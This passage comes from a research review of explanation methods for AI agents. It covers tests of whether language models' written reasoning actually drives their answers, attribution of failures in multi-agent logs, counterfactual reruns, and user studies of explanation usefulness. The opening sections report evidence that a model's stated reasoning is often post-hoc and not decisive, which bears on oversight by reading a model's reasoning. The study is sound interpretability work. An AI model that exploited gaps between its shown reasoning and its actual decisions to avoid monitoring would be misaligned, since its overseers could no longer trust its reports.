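The hint test can't show whether the reasons a model does give had any effect, so researchers test this by altering the written reasoning. Young describes early experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

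In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after each sentence and made them answer immediately, using only problems where reasoning clearly helped. Usually a single sentence moved the model from uncertainty to its final answer, often well before the end of the reasoning. The model gemma-4-26B typically settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Much of the remaining text was doubts and rechecks that didn't change the answer. If robot 1 writes "Let me make sure the corridor is occupied" late in its reasoning, the operator shouldn't assume the check affected the decision.

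Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Changing 20% of the numbers before the settling point left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer, but the 28% of runs in which changing half of its numbers changed the answer suggest some influence. The later text often states the answer, and a model may copy it from there. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that removing the line stating the answer made a small model almost twenty times less sensitive to edits near the end of the reasoning.

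Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of a model's written reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so a wrong answer suggested that it had followed the altered step. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, gave wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. Comparisons using the same kinds of edit also supported a link between a problem's difficulty and the model's reliance on its written steps. On easy problems, the model could apparently reach the answer without relying on what it had written.

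In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. The paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another, so the percentages may be based on few examples. The mathematics figure also conflicts with Jia and Mu's result for school mathematics, where the answer nearly always stayed the same. The two studies used different models, problems and edits, so a single percentage for how much a model relies on its reasoning would be misleading.

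An agent's written reasoning may have affected its answer even if editing that reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose an engineer changes "Robot 2 is in the corridor" to "The corridor is empty", and robot 1 still waits. Its model may have detected that the sentence contradicts the camera image and corrected it. Khanzadeh often found such corrections and treats them as evidence that the reasoning was post-hoc, but a model evidently has to process a false sentence to correct it. To test whether the model corrected the sentence or ignored it, the engineer could change the camera image to match the edited sentence, and then change the image without editing the sentence.

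All of these experiments used questions with short answers. A robot's log contains many decisions, each made after new observations, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to how well an agent's written reasoning explains what it did.

### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of language-model agents fails, the log may contain dozens of messages, each with a plausible reason. Suppose a clerk agent misreads a label and records robot 2's urgent parcel as ordinary. The dispatcher agent then gives the two robots equal priority and sends robot 1 first, so robot 2's parcel arrives late. The delay becomes visible when robot 1 enters the corridor, but changing robot 1's instructions would not correct the clerk agent's error.

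Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that identifying the right agent is easier than identifying the right step, because one agent may have many entries in the log.

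Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), all the agents ran on GPT-4o, so the logs contain the mistakes of a 2024 model. Zhang and colleagues tried having a language model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly narrow the search to one half.

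Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, add a map of how the steps depend on one another:

1. A language model lists suspicious steps.
2. It links an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step wouldn't have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. It proposes a decisive error from this map and the full log.
4. A second language model follows the links backwards and forwards from that step. It estimates how the outcome would change as more of the log is corrected, and looks for the step whose correction helps most.

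The table shows how often each method named the exact step, averaged over six language models. ECHO was the strongest earlier method.

| Method | 126 shorter runs (8.7 steps on average) | 58 longer runs (51.6 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 20.8% | 3.7% |
| Step by step | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Repeated halving | 25.1% | 8.3% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| DCFA | 44.8% | 20.7% |

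DCFA's best result on the longer runs was 24.1%, with GPT-5, so an engineer who trusted it would start at the wrong step about three times out of four. The fourth stage raised overall accuracy only from 30.1% to 32.7%, while increasing the running time from about 32 seconds to 300. DCFA also receives the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a real failure may not have. *BLADE* (2026) tests methods without giving them that answer.

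An approximate location can still save time. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method identified the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When runs, depending on the language model, and came within three steps in about 60%. However, three steps either way covers most of a nine-step log.

DCFA uses a language model to estimate what each correction would have changed, without running the agents again. In one example, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, a coordinating agent passed them on, and an assistant made up an answer. DCFA attributed the failure to the assistant because the model estimated that correcting either earlier step wouldn't have been enough. That estimate may be right, but only a new run with complete definitions could show whether the assistant would still have failed.

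People also find long logs difficult. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled each of 486 failed runs by single agents. They agreed almost perfectly on the critical step in customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps (kappa 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less in programming tasks averaging 120 steps (0.67). *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows multiple perspectives on a failure and also scores the reasons given for blaming a step.

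Who&When Pro avoids disputed labels by creating failures with a known cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed, 12,326 in all. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a method can recognise the inserted errors without understanding the failure. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56% to 59%.

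That system also stopped recording reasoning after the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. Language models trained on its labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning to the later steps. A high score on artificial failures therefore doesn't show that a method can explain real ones. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones.

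An engineer who correctly attributes a failure to the clerk agent misreading the label knows where to intervene, but not why the agent misread it. *VERSE* (2026) examined diagnoses of 1,354 runs with one inserted fault and found that reading a log reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than its location. Its system can therefore test a diagnosis before changing the agent.

### Running the agent again with a different instruction

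An operator who wrote "Keep the corridor clear" may suspect that this instruction made robot 1 wait. They could run it again with "Get across as quickly as possible" and see whether the robot takes the detour. But language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose robot 1 waits in 70% of runs with the original instruction and takes the detour in the rest. Two runs with that same instruction will then differ 42% of the time. So if the robot takes the detour after the operator edits the instruction, it might have done so without the edit.

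*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this by reusing the random numbers from the original run. At each point, the language model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) v a probability P(v). The program adds a random number U(v) to log P(v) and chooses the option with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, the program chooses each option with probability exactly P(v). For the new run, the program keeps the random numbers and lets only the probabilities change.

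The table applies this to a single choice by robot 1, with random numbers of 0.2 for waiting and 0.5 for the detour.

| Instruction | Probability of waiting | Total for waiting | Total for the detour | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | −0.16 | −0.70 | Wait |
| Small edit | 60% | −0.31 | −0.42 | Wait |
| Large edit | 40% | −0.72 | −0.01 | Detour |

The original instruction now always produces the original action, so any change comes from the edit.

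Chance also affects the environment, and those random numbers aren't available to the program. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the hidden conditions from the original action and its results. A simulator then applies the new action under those conditions, and the language model writes a new report. In the corridor, if robot 2 crossed unusually slowly in the original run, it should cross just as slowly in the new one.

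A test of the method used an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. In each of 100 cases, a GPT-4 judge compared three reports with the one the operator would have received under the same conditions. The judge rated the method's report closest in 92 cases, the report from a fresh run on the actual system closest in eight, and the report from a fresh simulation closest in none. A fresh run can use the real environment and still give a worse answer about a past event, because its conditions are different.

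The test favoured the method because the "actual system" was itself a simulation, and the method used a simplified version of it. The agent, based on the small model Llama 3 8B, made one configuration decision per run, and the edits changed only settings such as the number of users or the amount of traffic. Runs would be harder to compare if the agent made many decisions. Once the two texts differ by one word, they may no longer line up, and the same random numbers would then apply to different choices. A different sampling method could also give the same probabilities but a different answer about what would have happened.

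The method needs the model's probabilities and the random numbers from the original run. A warehouse that rents access to a language model may not get these, but it can still run each instruction many times from the same starting point. If robot 1 waits in 70 of 100 runs with the original instruction and 40 of 100 with the new one, the operator can tell that the wording affects how often the robot waits, but not whether it caused this morning's wait.

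## How do fidelity, usability and generality trade off?

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Usability is how much it helps people make predictions, choices or corrections, and generality is how many systems and environments a method works for without being rebuilt. A language-model agent's written reasoning is easy to read, but it may have had little effect on what the agent did. Comparisons of explanation methods therefore need to measure fidelity and usability separately, along with the work each method takes to set up somewhere new.

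### Fidelity in the log and under intervention

The simplest measure of fidelity is how often an explanation agrees with recorded decisions. Suppose an engineer fits a surrogate to robot 1's network and gets the rule "wait if the corridor is occupied", which matches 96 of 100 logged decisions. This number needs a baseline, because if robot 1 waited in only 10 of those decisions, a rule that always predicted driving would match 90.

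The engineer also can't tell from the log whether the network is reacting to the warning lamp, which was on in exactly those logged cases where the corridor was occupied. The rule "wait if the lamp is on" therefore matches the same 96 decisions. To tell the two rules apart, the engineer switches the lamp on while the corridor is empty and runs 20 trials with robot 1. The surrogate predicts that the robot will drive, but it drives in only 5 trials and waits in the other 15 because the network mostly follows the lamp. The surrogate's agreement with the network drops from 96% to 25%, while the lamp rule scores 75%.

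Pooling all the cases would give 101 matches out of 120, or 84%. That figure depends mostly on how many cases of each kind the engineer included, so the two results are more useful reported separately. Neither covers the most dangerous case, a broken lamp and an occupied corridor, which the engineer would have to test in a simulator or with a dummy robot.

Agreement on single decisions can also overstate how well a surrogate predicts a whole run. If a surrogate has an independent 96% chance of matching each decision, it matches all 20 decisions in a 20-decision run only 44% of the time.

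Saulières lists several other measures. Rosenfeld's measure compares how well the surrogate and the original system perform. This is useful if the surrogate will take over control, but two policies can earn almost the same reward while choosing different actions in nearly every state, as Bastani and colleagues' example showed. In a measure by Wäldchen and colleagues, an agent plays Connect Four while seeing only the parts of the board that an explanation marks as important. If the agent wins, those parts contained enough information to play well, but the original system may have used other parts.

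### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people do with an explanation as well as what they think of it. Ratings can depend on who answers and how researchers phrase the questions. The table applies their main measures to the corridor.

| Measure | Question in the corridor | Main weakness |
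|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will robot 1 wait or drive? | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long tasks |
| Goal | Is robot 1 minimizing its own time or the team's? | Needs several agents trained for different goals |
| Counterfactual | What change would make robot 1 drive? | The explanation may already contain the answer |
| Task success | Do the operator and the robots deliver more parcels? | People may succeed without the explanation |
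| Conflict | How often do a forklift driver and robot 1 block each other? | Hard to measure |
| Time | How long does the operator take to answer? | Varies for many unrelated reasons |

Response time is easier to interpret when participants have a fixed priority between speed and accuracy. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) told participants to put accuracy before speed, then used response time as its main measure and recorded accuracy and perceived difficulty separately.

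A prediction test can miss the same problem that a log can. An operator who has learned the rule "wait if the corridor is occupied" could predict 96 of the 100 logged decisions and still be wrong about the lamp. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) avoids this by testing people in a changed environment. Participants who had seen counterfactual trajectories correctly identified the agent's behaviour there 36% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had seen random trajectories. However, each group had only ten people, and the difference was much smaller (69% against 63%) when participants had to predict whether the agent would succeed.

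### Explanations people like and explanations that help

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates, using models that classified film reviews and predicted people's incomes. In one test, participants studied examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs, then predicted again after seeing explanations for the same examples. In the other test, they predicted how a model would respond to an edited input, before and after seeing an explanation of its response to the original.

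This design prevents several easy ways of scoring well. The explanations never covered the inputs for which participants had to predict the model's output, and participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer because the model was wrong in half of the cases. They had already seen the examples without explanations, so any improvement should come from the explanations or from practice.

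Two results were significant. LIME, which fits a weighted sum of features to a model's outputs around one input, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. A method that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. But with 20 overlapping comparisons, about one significant result could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. A combination of four methods was among the highest rated but didn't clearly improve accuracy, with a gain of only 0.3 points on the income data. A rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and a similar range for incomes. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't rule out a link, but the result suggests that asking people to rate an explanation is a poor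 substitute for testing it.

Other prediction tests have also given mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites one study where highlighting parts of an image didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions, and another that found two types of explanation useful.

These studies are about classifiers. Sado and colleagues cite Hase and Bansal's results when discussing goal-driven agents in their preprint, but Hase and Bansal's participants never had to predict a sequence of actions. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) studied goal-driven agents in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as soon as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour.

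| Explanation | Correct goal (25% by guessing) | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and graph of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The next-action description was nearly useless for this task, but people thought they understood it almost as well as the video. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. The expected rewards had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings, but much of that accuracy came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards. The task also favours explanations of the future, and Towers had helped develop both of the more accurate methods.

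People can rate an explanation as less useful even when it helps them perform better. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted what a simulated car would do on a highway, given its policy as a decision tree, a text, a simplified text or a program. Those with the tree made significantly more correct predictions than those with either text, but participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree.

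The exception was people with little computing experience, who predicted better with the simplified text. Before the test, some participants watched the car reach the finish line and others watched it crash under the same policy. Those who saw it finish had a more positive attitude to the system but didn't predict its behavior significantly better. A demonstration where everything goes well can therefore improve an explanation's ratings without making the explanation more useful.

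*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) provides a counterexample. People who received explanations were much better at identifying why an agent was having trouble, and they were also more satisfied. The next table compares this result with those of other studies that measured both.

| Study | Comparison | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Language models or templates | No significant difference | Language models more helpful |
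| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | New summaries or separate graphs | 4.25 or 3.1 correct out of 6 | New summaries higher on 1 of 7 scales |
| Boggess and colleagues, answers | New answers or baseline | New answers better | New answers higher on all 7 scales |
| *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* | Tree or simplified text | Tree better | Text more useful |
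| Towers and colleagues | Video or next action | 53.0% or 28.7% correct | Nearly equal |
| *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* | Explanation or none | 64.9% or 26.5% correct | Explanation more satisfying |

Ratings and performance agreed in the two comparisons where one group lacked information that the questions required. In three of the other four, both options presented much the same information in different forms. People may be able to tell when an explanation leaves out what they need, but be worse at judging which of two presentations will help them perform better. Six comparisons are too few to establish this, and they were not selected systematically.

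### Why two faithful explanations can disagree

Some limits on fidelity are mathematical. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular post-hoc methods, including LIME, all do a version of the same thing. Given a model f and an input x₀, they look for the simple model g that best imitates f near x₀:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here ξ is a random change to the input, ℓ measures how far g is from f after that change, and the minimum is over a class of simple models, usually weighted sums. The methods differ in which changes they use, called the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the error.

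Explanation methods can disagree about the same decision because they test different changes to the input. Suppose robot 1 has a sensor that reads 0 when the corridor is empty and up to 10 when another robot is close. Its network makes it wait whenever the reading is above 3, and the reading is now 8. Under a method that makes tiny changes, the reading has no effect, since the robot waits at 7.9 and at 8.1. Under a method that sets the reading to 0, the robot no longer waits, so the whole decision is attributed to the reading. Both results are correct for the changes tested. An operator who asks whether the other robot mattered needs the second result, while an engineer worried about sensor noise needs the first.

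Han and colleagues also proved that no such explanation can be faithful everywhere unless the model is itself simple. Suppose d is the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs, which is 0 if f belongs to that class. Even an explanation that fits perfectly around x₀ then has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. In the sensor example, a straight line can't follow the jump from "drive" to "wait" at 3, so every line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere.

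The theorem is weaker in practice than it may seem, because the neighbourhood where an explanation does badly could consist of inputs that never occur. It mainly shows that asking for the most faithful explanation makes sense only after choosing which changes matter. Han and colleagues note that practitioners facing conflicting explanations often choose by personal preference, which the rating studies suggest is a poor guide.

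*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common post-hoc explanations aren't informative if the user makes no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones. They become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust. For example, an operator who learns that small changes to an input around 8 have no effect can't infer what happens at 2 without knowing something about how abruptly the network's behaviour can change.

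These results apply to a learned policy's individual decisions, because the theorem covers any function and a policy's score for an action such as "wait" is a function of the current state. They don't apply to explanations that compare plan costs or quote a log, since these don't imitate the system with a simpler function. The results also don't account for how a policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. A surrogate that is accurate near today's states may be inaccurate in the states reached after one different action.

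### What "domain-agnostic" methods still need

Sado and colleagues' preprint describes domain-agnostic and post-hoc techniques as "allowing cross-platform usability", but many of them need new material for each domain, as Madumal and colleagues' causal model does. Hase and Bansal apply the term "domain-agnostic" to LIME and to Anchor, which looks for a short rule that predicts the model's output with high probability. Users still have to specify the features, however, and the way to alter an input depends on the domain.

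| Method | Vocabulary | Source of cases | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Anchor | Features | A way to alter inputs | None |
| Hayes and Shah's policy explanation | Predicates | Recorded runs | A phrase for each predicate |
| Boggess and colleagues' answers | Conditions relevant to each task | Simulated episodes | Sentence templates |
| Fouilhé and colleagues' interface | Predicates and objects | A planning model | Examples in the prompts |

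Eleven of the twelve cells contain an input that someone has to provide, and CEMA and AXIS would add a simulator. But counting inputs is only a rough measure of generality, because some take far more work to provide than others. A planner needs its predicates and planning model anyway, and sentence templates may work in many domains with little change. Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts need examples of how to select and summarise explanations, which they describe as a domain-specific design choice.

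Gaps in the vocabulary can also reduce fidelity. Without a predicate for the warning lamp, Hayes and Shah's program might produce the occupied-corridor rule, which scored 5 out of 20 when the engineer changed the lamp.

A better measure would record how long it takes to prepare these inputs for a new domain, then test fidelity and usability again there. A method may run in several domains without evidence that it helps people in all of them. Boggess and colleagues ran their program in four domains, all grid worlds, but the maps in their study of query answers showed search-and-rescue missions. Fouilhé and colleagues compared the interfaces on a single planning task.

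### Which trade-offs are avoidable

In the lamp example, the engineer could improve fidelity without making the explanation harder to use, but this took more preparation. "Wait if the corridor is occupied" and "wait if the lamp is on" each contain one condition. The first rule was less faithful because nobody had tested it in cases where the lamp's state didn't match the corridor's. Finding the better rule took 20 more runs and someone who thought of the lamp.

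When a policy really is complicated, Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes applies, because a short description of all the policy's behaviour has to leave something out. An explanation of a single decision can still be short and accurate, but it doesn't give the operator a general rule for predicting the next decision.

Generality can also reduce fidelity, because a method that works on every system can use only what all systems provide, such as inputs and outputs, and can't rely on, for example, a log of beliefs. Interventions can partly make up for this lack of access. An engineer who can control the lamp and the corridor can find out which of them robot 1 responds to without seeing inside its network, but may need many runs if there are dozens of possible causes.

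Usability and generality conflict partly because users differ. In the highway study, the tree worked best overall but not for people with little computing experience. A system could derive both a tree and a simplified text from the same policy and let people choose, although they might choose the format they like rather than the one that helps them more.

### How often researchers test their methods

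Anjomshoae and colleagues found that 32% of the 62 papers in their 2019 review had no evaluation, 59% had a user study, and 9% used algorithmic measures. Many of the user studies involved fairly simple scenarios. The reviewers rated the presentation of results as good in 12 papers and poor in 27.

User studies are less common in explainable reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues cite a survey by Milani and colleagues that found them in only 16 of 74 papers. Saulières's October 2026 survey found them in 55 of 238, or 23%. Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed a different field, with many papers on human-robot interaction, so the lower share here doesn't mean that evaluation has declined since 2019.

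Cost is one reason few evaluations involve people. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanations of reinforcement learning, measures only fidelity and stability. It leaves out human judgements because they depend on the testers' skill and take extra time and money. Leaving them out makes methods easier to compare, but a high score can't show that anyone will understand the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers find that researchers who do involve people commonly rely on ratings.

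Comparisons between methods are just as rare. Saulières found that only 55 of the 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another reinforcement learning method. For teams of agents, a suitable method to compare with may not exist. Boggess and colleagues found no existing method for summarising decentralised policies or answering questions about them, so they adapted two single-agent methods as baselines. Their results show an improvement over explaining each agent separately, but can't show how their method would compare with another designed for teams.
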